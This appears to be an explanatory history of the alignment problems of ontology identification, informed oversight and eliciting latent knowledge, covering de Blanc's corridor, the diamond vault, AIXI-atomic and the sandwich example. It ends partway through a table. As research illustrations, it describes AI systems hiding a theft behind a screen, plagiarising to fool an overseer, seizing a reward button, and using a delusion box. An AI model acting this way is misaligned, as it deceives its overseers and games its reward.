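# How ontology identification and informed oversight led to eliciting latent knowledge

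## The three problems and the vocabulary they share

Eliciting latent knowledge is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their builders intend. It concerns systems that represent facts people cannot observe, and the aim is to train such a system to report those facts truthfully. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation that Paul Christiano had founded. Much of the problem predated that paper. Researchers at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had worked since 2011 on what they came to call ontology identification, and Christiano had written about informed oversight in 2016.

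An example from the 2021 document contains all three problems. A camera points at a diamond in a vault. A computer system controls the vault's doors and defences, and part of that system is a model that takes the camera's picture and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. For some plan, the model predicts that tomorrow's picture will look just like today's. The diamond may still be there, or the plan may let a thief take it and leave a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The prediction is equally accurate in both cases because it is only about the picture. In the second case, though, the model could hardly have predicted the picture correctly without taking the screen into account somewhere in its computation.

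The owner wants the diamond itself, so a goal written for this system has to refer to the diamond rather than an image of it. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in the model corresponds to "diamond" when nobody wrote the model by hand and further learning may change how it represents things.

Suppose a person scores each plan and the system learns from the scores. Informed oversight is the problem of giving this person everything the system has worked out about how good the plan is, so that a plan that hides a theft behind a screen gets a low score.

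Finally, suppose the owner wants to ask the model whether the diamond is still there. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the model to answer from what it represents about the vault, even though people can check its answers only when they can tell for themselves what happened.

### World models and goals

A world model is the part of a system that represents its environment and predicts what will happen there. Its ontology is the set of states, objects and relations it uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because two world models can predict the same pictures while describing the world very differently. One might describe the vault as a room with a door, a pedestal and a diamond. Another might contain only the positions of atoms, so finding the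 diamond would require knowing which pattern of carbon atoms to look for. A learned model may fit neither description. Researchers call it an ontology mismatch when a model's variables don't correspond in a simple way to the concepts people use.

Decision theory represents a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. For the vault, let U(s) = 1 if the diamond is inside in state s, and U(s) = 0 if it is not. The camera provides an observation, o(s), rather than the state itself. Let s₁ be the state in which the diamond sits on its pedestal, and s₂ the state in which it is gone and a perfect screen shows it in place. The two pictures are identical, o(s₁) = o(s₂), so any score R that depends only on the picture gives both states the same value, R(o(s₁)) = R(o(s₂)). Since U(s₁) = 1 and U(s₂) = 0, no such R can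 equal U in both states.

U is an environmental goal, meaning a goal about the state of the world, and R is a goal about sensor readings. With more cameras, fewer states would look alike. Christiano and colleagues thought adding sensors was sensible but did not want to rely on it, since a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat those sensors too.

To give the system U directly, someone has to write U in terms of the states the model uses, which requires an ontology the programmer can read. De Blanc pointed out that programmers can usually read an ontology they designed, but may not be able to read one that an agent learned from experience. An agent may also adopt a new ontology that lacks the objects its goal refers to. The goal then no longer has a defined value, a situation de Blanc named an ontological crisis.

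### Labels, rewards and overseers

In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "no cat". In reinforcement learning, the system acts without being given the right answer, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. The overseer is the person or system that sets the reward by evaluating the outputs.

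MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk that the institute posted in February 2017, describes an AI system that writes a story for a human to score. Reinforcement learning pushes the system towards stories that the human will score highly, which are the same as good stories only if the human understands them well enough to score them correctly. The system might plagiarise, which is easier than detecting plagiarism because the person checking may have to search a large pool of texts. The talk also describes a robot that makes sandwiches for a human to rate. If the robot is capable enough, the best action by the standard of reinforcement learning is to take the reward button away from the human and press it itself.

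The vault's prediction model needs no overseer, because tomorrow's footage automatically provides the right answer for today's prediction. These answers are unlimited, so the model can keep improving even after it predicts the footage better than any person could. For the question about the diamond, a person must label each case, and the labels can only be as good as that person's understanding of what happened. If I had to choose one main source of the later problem's difficulty, it would be this difference.

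### Why nobody can simply look

Modern learned models are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic in which each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, combines them and passes the results on. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the error on the training data. The numbers the network computes between a particular input and its output are its activations. An engineer can print out every weight and activation.

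A network's activations are not labeled. Training rewards accurate outputs regardless of how the network arranges its intermediate results, so no particular activation has to represent the diamond. Christiano and colleagues allowed that a single neuron, one unit of the network, might represent whether there is a diamond in the room, which would make the answer fairly easy to read off. They worried about cases in which a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals.

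A neuron's activation might be high whenever the diamond is present and low whenever it is absent, in every case that people have checked. The neuron may represent the diamond, or it may represent whether a human watching the video would believe the diamond is there. These checks can't distinguish the two possibilities, because the human was right in every case. The possibilities would predict different activations if a screen in front of the camera still showed the diamond after it was gone.

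"Latent knowledge" is information that a model represents and uses but that does not appear in its outputs. The term does not imply that the model is conscious or has beliefs. The argument that a model has such knowledge is indirect. It would be hard to explain how the model accurately predicted the faked picture if nothing inside it represented the fakery.

### Two research settings

The older work at the Singularity Institute and MIRI studied idealised agents, often with unlimited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) defended this approach in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by pointing to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible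 moves. No computer can search the full tree, but the description gave programmers concepts for judging their practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable description for an agent that pursues goals in the real world.

They started from AIXI, a mathematical agent by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and acts to maximise the reward it receives as input. Even with unlimited computation, AIXI has no way to pursue diamonds. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and as LessWrong's *ontology identification* explains, one can interpret such a program's output, because it has to match the feed from the agent's webcam, but no general rule translates the program's internals into a statement about carbon atoms. Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked how to locate the ontology of a goal within a given world model, and which types of world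 model make that possible.

Christiano worked on a different question, which was how to train a learning system on evaluations of its output. In this setting, the goal exists only in the overseer's judgements, which the system receives as rewards, and nobody writes a utility function. The entry *Informed oversight* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where MIRI researchers wrote about alignment, stresses that oversight can be difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. The overseer may still lack a fact it needs to judge the output, such as which book the agent copied from.

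An idealised agent may have a clear goal that refers to nothing in its world model. Even an overseer who understands the goal may reward the wrong plan because they lack information.

By 2016 MIRI had added a second research agenda, focused on machine learning, to its older one. MIRI described the older agenda as agnostic about how a future system would work, while the new one assumed that advanced systems would resemble the machine learning systems of the time in many ways. The talk lists informed oversight, a name it credits to Christiano, among the new agenda's problems. The question is whether a system that writes a story could also learn to output a report that helps the overseer evaluate the story. The talk separately lists the problem of training a system to value a finished sandwich itself rather than the reward that stands in for one. The overseer would have to judge the report too,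 and the published notes to the talk already include the question of whether it would have the same problems as the story.

### Documents and lines of descent

These are the main documents in the period:

- May 2011: de Blanc describes ontological crises and tries out a method for resolving them.
- 2014: Soares and Fallenstein make ontology identification one of the technical problems in MIRI's research agenda.
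- 2015: Nate Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, discusses the problem at greater length.
- April 2015: Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power.
- 2016: Christiano publishes his post on informed oversight.
- 2016: Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, put informed oversight and environmental goals on one agenda.
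- 2019: Christiano, in *Towards Formalizing Universality*, tries to define what it means for an overseer to know everything that another computation knows.
- 2020: John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what in the world, or in another world model, corresponds to the variables in an agent's own model.
- 2021: Christiano, in *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly Instead of Predicting Human Answers*, looks for a training method that favours honest answers.
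- December 2021: Christiano and colleagues pose the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Similarity between two documents is poor evidence that the earlier one led to the later one, even if listing them by date suggests it. Anyone who thinks for long about a camera pointed at a diamond is likely to notice that the image is not the diamond, so people can reach the same idea independently. Citations, shared authors, and recorded discussions are better evidence. But a citation shows only that the author knew of the earlier text by the time of publication, which may have been well after the idea took shape. A shared author makes continuity likely, though people also change their minds and start again. Discussions often leave no record except an acknowledgment. De Blanc, for example, thanks Roko Mijic, with whom he discussed these ideas in 2009, so the subject is at least two years older than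 its first paper.

Christiano and colleagues explicitly cite earlier work on ontology identification. They call de Blanc's paper the first write-up of the problem that they know of, and they say MIRI's researchers deserve significant credit for their early interest in it. They considered the title "narrow ontology identification" for their own work but dropped it after discussion with other researchers, some of them at MIRI. ARC also describes the core difficulty as closely related to ontology identification in its announcement. MIRI's 2014 agenda had already cited Christiano's work, though on logical uncertainty rather than this problem.

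The 2021 document cites informed oversight briefly, as one item in a footnote listing earlier thinking about methods for training AI with AI assistance. But Christiano wrote the 2016 post on informed oversight and also co-wrote the 2021 document.

According to the 2021 document, Christiano came to ontology identification after considering a more ominous failure, in which training produces a competent agent with aims of its own. That led him to methods for learning what such an agent knows without building the agent, and ontology identification emerged as the most obvious core difficulty for those methods. This account does not begin with MIRI's papers, so he may have reached MIRI's problem largely on his own, though it is unclear from the citations alone how much he took from the earlier work.

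## Carrying a goal from an old world model to a new one

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) uses a household robot to illustrate what de Blanc had named an ontological crisis the year before. The robot collects spare change. Its world model contains coins, sofas and pets, and its utility function takes a list of such objects as input. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function receives particles instead of objects with shapes and colours, returns an error, and the robot crashes. An agent in this position can't rank its plans until something supplies utilities for the states of the new model.

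A crash is easy to notice, but LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* warns that a change of ontology could also alter an agent's behaviour without anyone noticing until something goes wrong.

Goals about percepts, meaning the agent's own inputs, avoid the crisis because the set of possible inputs stays the same however the agent models their causes. AIXI's goal is of this kind. De Blanc rejected this approach because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the environment, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that supplies the signal. He wanted the utility function itself to refer to the environment, so he needed a way to translate it from the old world model to the new one.

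De Blanc wanted a programmer to write one ontology by hand, define a utility function on it, and let a procedure translate that function into other ontologies. He expected that in practice an agent would spread its belief over many ontologies, and that every translation would be complete before anyone switched the agent on. The paper covers only two ontologies, an old one, O₀, and a new one, O₁. He called his method ad hoc and said he meant to open the subject, not settle it.

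### Matching two models of the same environment

De Blanc's ontologies are finite state models. Each has a finite list of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "move left". The model then enters a state, with probabilities that depend on the motor symbol and the previous state. It then produces a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the state just entered.

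In a model with n states, each motor symbol x has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ. Each column of Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state from one starting state. The output matrix A has one column for each state and one row for each sensor symbol. Both models use the same motor and sensor symbols, because those belong to the agent's body.

The translation runs from the new model to the old one. A map φ takes a new state and returns a probability distribution over old states. Since the utility function U already covers the old states, the composed function U∘φ covers the new ones:

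(U∘φ)(s) = Σₜ φ(t|s) · U(t)

A new state gets the utility of the old state that φ matches it to, or a weighted average of the two utilities if φ splits it between two old states.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. Two models are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their states preserves all transition and output probabilities. φ should be such a matching for isomorphic models and close to one for nearly isomorphic models. He expected the two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality.

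He therefore added a second map from old states to new ones, which he wrote φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and required that each model be able to simulate the other. Computer scientists call this bisimulation. One can predict the effect of action x in the new model by translating the starting state into the old model with φ, applying T₀ˣ, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. This prediction should be close to what T₁ˣ gives directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict similar sensor data, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

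De Blanc measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)), which says how poor a forecast Q is when outcomes actually follow P. It is zero if P and Q agree. If P makes an outcome certain and Q gives it probability one half, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If Q gives that outcome no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. For a pair of matrices, he added up the divergences of the columns, with each model's own matrix as P and the translated one as Q. The two maps should together minimise

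Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The paper's printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms. The matrix dimensions in these products don't match, so the version above follows the paper's verbal description instead.

### The long corridor

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc thought it most plausible that the agent should still go to the right end, and much less plausible that it should stop one step short.

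He searched for the two maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search can get stuck where no small change helps, so he ran it 10 times and kept the best result.

| New location | Old location under φ | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "second from the left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
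| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the goal "right end", the result agrees with de Blanc's intuition. The last column, which is not in his paper, applies his published φ to a different goal.

No map between these corridors can be perfect. In the new model, an agent at location 2 that moves right arrives at location 3. In the old model, which has four locations, the translated agent also moves from location 2 to location 3. The published φ⁻¹ maps old location 3 back to new location 3 with probability 0.283 and to new location 4 with probability 0.715, so the simulation usually puts the agent one location too far to the right.

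De Blanc observed that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true at the two ends of the new corridor, but by his figures, an agent that starts in the middle returns there with probability only 0.276 and otherwise usually lands on a neighbouring location.

The example is also an easy test, because "right end" has its own sensor symbol. An agent whose goal was to receive that symbol would behave the same way in both corridors and would need no φ, although de Blanc had set out to avoid this kind of goal. "Second from the left" is harder because the agent sees the same thing at every location between the ends.

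### When the old goal has two readings

In the four-location corridor, the second location from the left is one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits location 2 and the second fits location 3.

Suppose the owner chose the spot because there is a charging socket one step from the left wall. Location 2 should then have utility 1 and the middle should have 0. If the owner instead wanted the robot two steps from a door at the right end, the middle should have utility 1 and location 2 should have 0. The old utility function is (0, 1, 0, 0) in both cases, and neither the transition matrices nor the output matrices record the owner's reason, so the method returns 1 for location 2 and 0.503 for the middle either way.

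That figure would affect what the agent does. Given a choice between a guaranteed place in the middle and a coin flip between location 2 and somewhere worthless, it would choose the middle, because the expected utilities are 0.503 and 0.5. The method has thus used a comparison of how agents move in two corridors to settle a question about what the owner values. I think this is the method's most serious problem, more serious than the amount of computation it needs, because a faster search would return the same number.

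The number depends partly on the choice of divergence. In the first forum discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a commenter asked why he had used Kullback–Leibler divergence, since it isn't symmetric and the paper doesn't justify it. In the corridor, if φ matched the middle entirely to old location 2, the translated model would predict that a step left leads to the left end with certainty, while the new model puts the agent at location 2. With the published φ⁻¹, that error would make the divergence infinite, so the measure favours splitting the middle between two old locations. A measure that penalised the error less might have allowed matching the middle to a single old location. The mirror-image match, to old location 3, would then have scored equally well, and the random starting numbers could have determined whether the middle was worth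 1 or 0.

Another reader objected that U∘φ produces the wrong shape of utility function. If utility rises along a line of 10 positions that turns out to have 100, the translated function could climb in 10 abrupt steps, when a smooth slope would be more natural. Someone replied that φ returns probabilities, so it can blend neighbouring values. In the corridor example, the published map does blend them, but the steps are uneven. It turns old utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4.

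The same reader wanted designers to supply preferences about utility functions, such as a preference for smooth ones, and use them to choose among the translations that fit the old values. The reader at least recognized that the models alone can't determine which translation is right. But someone still has to choose those preferences, and designers can't learn from a preference for smoothness whether the owner cared about the socket or the door.

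### States that look the same

Applying de Blanc's objective to the vault from the 2021 document, a case he did not consider, shows what happens when a new model contains a deception that the old one lacked. Suppose the old model has two states. In one, the diamond is present and the camera shows it. In the other, the diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The new model adds a third state, in which the diamond is gone but a screen shows it in place. The agent can only wait, and every state persists.

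Let q be the probability that φ matches the screen state to "present". The sensor term for that state is −log q, which is zero at q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. The whole sum is also smallest at q = 1, so U∘φ gives the faked vault the same utility as the real one. If some action would expose the screen, the transition terms would shift the best φ towards a mixture.

The problem would remain even if the programmer had thought of the screen in advance and given the old model all three states too. One map would match "present" to "present" and "screen" to "screen", and another would swap them. Both would score a perfect zero, because the two states produce the same pictures and persist in the same way. Differences in hidden behaviour could distinguish the maps, for example if both models allowed a theft to turn "present" into "screen" but never the reverse. But the match would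 then depend on the two models agreeing about events that no observation can check. The difficulty reappeared in 2021 with reporters that fit every observation and still mislead.

A more recent theorem, from Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025), is about how much agreement about observations can guarantee. It concerns two agents that assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that the agent doesn't observe directly. Each agent's latent accounts for the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂, so they are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell asked when the first agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the second agent's, whatever latent the second one uses.

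The guarantee holds exactly when one can also work out the first agent's latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Temperature nearly meets this condition for two separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium, since either chunk gives nearly the same estimate. The condition is necessary because the second agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent. A version of the result still holds when there are small errors.

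Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two pictures from the vault's camera. If a perfect screen is possible, neither picture determines whether the diamond is present, so "the diamond is present" fails the condition. A translation between two particular models might still exist, but their agreement about the pictures does not guarantee one.

### Whether the crisis happens at all

In de Blanc's paper, the programmer gives the agent one ontology, and the agent later switches to another. A forum commenter argued in 2011 that an AI can never abandon its ontology if its prior (its initial assignment of probabilities to hypotheses) and utility function both use it. The AI would either become more and more confused or, if the prior is rich enough, model the new observations using the old concepts. Its utility function would always apply, but it might no longer match reality as its designers intended.

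The corridor example suggests that the objection is correct about the agent but does not solve the designers' problem. An agent that can only think in terms of four locations could explain the extra step by supposing that either location 2 or location 3 has a near half and a far half. Both explanations fit all the observations. If its prior favours neither, the agent assigns probability one half to the middle of the corridor being "second from the left", which gives an expected utility of 0.5, almost the same as de Blanc's 0.503. This agent never has an ontological crisis, but its prior still determines the answer to the same question about the owner's wishes.

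De Blanc had partly anticipated this when he suggested dropping the distinction between uncertainty about which model is correct and uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. A designer could specify one large model, assign utilities to some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. De Blanc did not say how the agent should generalise.

A commenter under *Ontological Crisis in Humans* made a related argument about people. The commenter argued that people's preferences concern high-level things in a mental map of the world, and that the world already determines this map. Preferences therefore never become undefined, because one process turns the world into a map and a second turns the map into a judgement. This has the same form as U∘φ, with a person's senses and brain in the role of φ. Another participant asked what the first process could be, since it would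 have to accept any possible state of the world as input. Wei Dai had written in the post that people have little idea how to translate their utility functions into the terms of actual physics. He thought they mostly keep their everyday ontology and consult physics formulas for limited purposes.

The sharpest criticism in the forum discussion of May 2011 was that choosing and upgrading ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms is "doomed or at least highly premature". Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, was more hopeful about dividing the work, and argued that "ontology identification" covers several problems that need different methods. Sometimes a model becomes more or less detailed, as when subatomic physics replaces atomic theory. Sometimes the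 level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another.

The long corridor is a mild example of a change of detail. Pärnpuu also describes goals that turn out to have no object, such as finding a sister who doesn't exist. De Blanc's φ can't represent that discovery because it must match every new state to a mixture of old ones. If every state in the old model included a sister, every new state will appear to include her too.

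Even when the two models are similar, the method takes too much computation if they are large, as De Blanc acknowledged. A model that tracks 20 independent yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ states, a little over a million, and φ between two such models has about a trillion entries. He left continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and replacement sensors or motors to others.

A faster search would still need an O₀ in which a programmer has marked the states where the goal holds. If a system learns even its first world model from data, nobody has marked those states, so there is no U to compose with φ.

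## Finding a human concept inside a learned world model

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to avoid de Blanc's hand-written initial ontology. The theory they started from describes an environment as a computer program plus a record of the agent's actions and observations. A goal about diamond refers to atoms, so someone has to find the atoms in the program. This is harder if the goal rests on outdated physics, because a program that models quantum physics may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to the atoms of an older theory.

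Pärnpuu credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, with a broader definition that also covers later changes to the model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses this version most fully. It goes through a series of designs for an agent that makes diamonds and explains how each would probably fail.

### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky chose diamond as the goal because physics gives it a precise definition. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this arrangement. The problem is to write a program that, given an enormous but finite computer, would make about as much diamond as any agent could.

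Taken literally, the definition also counts the central carbon atom in a molecule of neopentane gas, because it is bonded to four other carbon atoms. But only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms qualifies, compared with nearly all of those in a large diamond, so an agent maximising the count would still make diamond. Yudkowsky would accept any sharp definition, as long as nothing could score higher than what people would recognise as diamond.

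Nobody knew how to write the program, even on paper with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky concluded that the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle to alignment, since this goal is simple. He also described an easier version, the unreflective diamond maximizer, which runs on a computer separate from the physical world and faces no agents that can predict its choices. These assumptions remove several puzzles about self-reference, and he thought ontology identification was plausibly the main difficulty left.

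The programmers could fail in two ways. First, they may not know what the universe is ultimately made of. Even if they define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, something unknown may underlie quarks. Arbital calls this the unknown substrate. Second, in the case of the unknown representation, they may know exactly what a diamond is and still not find it in the agent's model, because they don't know how the agent represents anything.

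The substrate makes for better thought experiments, but Arbital's article predicts that the representation would cause trouble much earlier, because a learning system is likely to find a more efficient way to encode diamonds long before it discovers new physics. According to Pärnpuu, neither was a practical problem yet in 2016, because programmers either fixed a model's structure themselves or kept control of its parameters while it learned.

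### Why AIXI has nowhere to look

AIXI-tl is a finite version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a prediction of what the agent will sense, including its reward. The agent gives more weight to programs that are simple and have predicted well so far. For a single step, it then picks the action *a* with the highest value of

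Σₕ P(h) · reward(h, a),

where P(h) is the current probability of program *h* and reward(h, a) is the reward that *h* predicts after *a*.

The agent can look up reward(h, a) in the program's output. To build an agent that maximises diamond, the designers would have to replace reward(h, a) with diamond(h, a), the amount of diamond in the world that *h* describes. This function would have to read the internals of every program on the list.

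One program might predict the webcam's pictures by tracking atoms. Arbital describes a much stranger possible program, which simulates a large universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves, then induces that civilisation to predict the pictures. To get a number out of this program, diamond(h, a) would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its members' thoughts, and find a concept that resembles "diamond". Even then, the civilisation might never have worked out how much diamond there is around the webcam.

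### An agent that believes only in atoms

The obvious response is to allow only hypotheses in a format that the programmers know. Suppose they work with the physics of 1900, which has atoms but no nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of such atoms. The simulation's code stores each atom's type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A short routine can count the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, which gives diamond(h, a) for every hypothesis.

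Classical physics makes false predictions even about the glow of hot objects, so the programmers in the thought experiment patch the simulation until it fits everything they have observed. They also tell the agent where it is. Every simulated universe contains a single indestructible computer, and the agent knows how to convert the simulated light that reaches its webcam into a predicted picture. Giving the agent this information assumes away a separate problem, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls induction: how an agent can infer a universe that contains and computes the agent.

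AIXI-atomic then runs in the real universe, where experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. None of its hypotheses describes such a universe directly. The simplest one that fits the results is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's webcam. The agent will therefore try to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Nobody can say what it would do as a result, but there is no reason to expect it to produce diamonds in the real universe.

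It would not help to add quantum universes to the list of hypotheses while keeping the same counting routine. The routine finds no type-6 atoms in a quantum universe, so it returns some constant *c* for all of them. Let ε be the probability that the agent still gives to atomic universes, and let D(a) be the diamond it expects in those universes after action *a*. The expected utility of *a* is

(1 − ε) · c + ε · D(a).

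The first term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses the action with the highest D(a), whether ε is one half or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An agent that assigns zero probability to quantum universes has ε = 1 and makes the same choice. In Arbital's metaphor, AIXI-atomic cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

Today's programmers would use quantum fields instead of atoms. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and a design that depends on quantum fields being the most fundamental level of physics could fail in the same way.

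The problem remains even if the system learns its goal from examples. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined programmers who label possible outcomes by the amount of diamond in them and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's initial world model. When the system switches to a nuclear model, the tool finds no atoms. The system becomes indifferent between all outcomes in its leading hypothesis, so the small remaining probability of a world with fundamental carbon again determines what it does.

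### Rebinding the goal

If a sensible agent that wanted diamonds discovered nuclei, it would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons. Arbital calls the problem of getting an agent to do this utility rebinding. The article claims that nobody has even a candidate formula for it, which seems too strong, since de Blanc's map between ontologies is a candidate. But his map needs two finite models whose states someone can list, and an agent that learned its own model of the universe would not come with such a list.

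Even a good formula would have to settle questions that the old goal left open, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight, so it weighs more, though it forms the same bonds. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 because he knew about neutrons and wrote "any number" of them. The programmers of AIXI-atomic could not have had a view on this question.

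Arbital's article compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something people should care about a great deal. Someone who has only met humans and rocks can apply the category easily. Once they learn that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, and that chimpanzees have some of these and lack others, any definition of "person" in those terms will either include chimpanzees or exclude them, and the new facts about brains don't determine which. It may be possible to separate out an easier problem, in which the agent rebinds "carbon" to the ordinary kind and asks someone about the rest.

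### Proposed ways to find the diamond

AIXI's hypotheses were too varied to read. AIXI-atomic avoided that problem, but its hypotheses were too narrow to be true. Arbital's article suggests looking for something in between, which it calls "transparent priors." These are classes of models general enough to explain any observations, but with a structure that a goal can refer to. One example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which from one moment to the next. In such a model, "the cause of this picture" has a meaning because one can follow the arrows back from the picture, which isn't possible in an arbitrary program.

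But a network general enough to explain anything can also represent a computer. Its variables might stand for memory cells and its arrows for wiring, while the relevant information about diamonds is in the software. AIXI-atomic's hypotheses took this form, even though every atom in them was labeled. The hope is that in a rich enough language, the simplest accurate model of the world would already have diamond as one of its categories. This is an open question, and the other proposals depend heavily on the answer.

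If the model contains diamond, a program could search for its structure. It would look for things made of six parts of one kind, six of a second and six of a third. Each of these things would be joined to four similar ones at the corners of a tetrahedron. The program could repeat the search whenever the representation changed, so nobody would need to know the category's number in advance. The programmers would still have to guess how the model would represent carbon.

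A realistic agent also wouldn't model everything in atoms. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. If its model of a ring contained a hard, sparkling stone and nothing smaller, the search would miss the diamond. Soares and Arbital's article therefore both suggested that multi-level models might help. These describe the same object at several levels of detail and connect the descriptions. If a model already linked "diamond" to a pattern of atoms, a new theory of atoms might require changing only what "diamond" was linked to. No one had a formal account of how probabilities would work in such a model, even with only two levels.

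Another proposal starts from labeled pictures and has the agent infer what caused them. Soares thought that a system might work out what the labels refer to with the same methods it uses to build its world model, and repeat this on the same training data whenever its model improved. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light that reached the lens, the stone, the pressure that formed it, and the photographer. The labels alone don't single out the stone. Arbital's article attributes another problem to Christiano. A very advanced agent might conclude that distant superintelligences are running simulations of agents just like it. If it can't tell whether it is one of these copies, the most probable cause of its pictures may be whatever those superintelligences put into the simulation.

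When several things in the model match, Arbital advises that the agent ask its programmers instead of acting on a weighted mixture of the matches. This would have handled de Blanc's corridor better, because a programmer could have said whether the charging socket or the door mattered. But the agent must first find its programmers. If it defines them as made of carbon atoms, the same discovery that made it need to ask may leave it unable to find them. If it defines them by signals on a particular webcam, it will have trouble when someone replaces the webcam, and it can satisfy the definition by controlling the signals.

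The article also describes conditions under which these problems might be avoidable. If a system carries out individual orders, uses known algorithms, and has a representation that doesn't change suddenly, its programmers might be able to read each update and repair the goal by hand. That was a reasonable hope for a system with internals people could read, but neural networks don't have them.

### The sandwich and the delusion box

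*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, restated the problem for systems that learn their world models from data, and called it the problem of generalizable environmental goals. The paper reviewed earlier attempts by Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard to give AIXI a utility function over states of the world. Those designs work once someone has specified what a state of the world is, which utility functions are plausible in advance, and how observations bear on them, but specifying what a state is was the original problem.

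The example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room. It has a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button when they see food. The system has learned a world model whose states are long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. To find one state that certainly includes a sandwich, a person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the researchers record the state the system infers, which they call G. The goal is then to bring about states similar to G.

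Similarity needs a definition, because G also includes the weather and the colour of the person's shirt. Taylor and colleagues proposed a function φ that compresses each state into a short list of numbers. The utility of a state S is minus the distance between its list and G's:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖.

The result depends on the choice of φ. They suggested choosing it so that φ(S) makes it easy to predict what the system would observe after S, for any actions it might take.

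| State | Sandwich in the room? | What the system observes now | What it would observe after moving the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: real sandwich | yes | a sandwich | a sandwich |
| B: photograph, rock on the scale, deceived person | no | a sandwich | a sheet of paper |
| C: delusion box | no | a sandwich | a sandwich |

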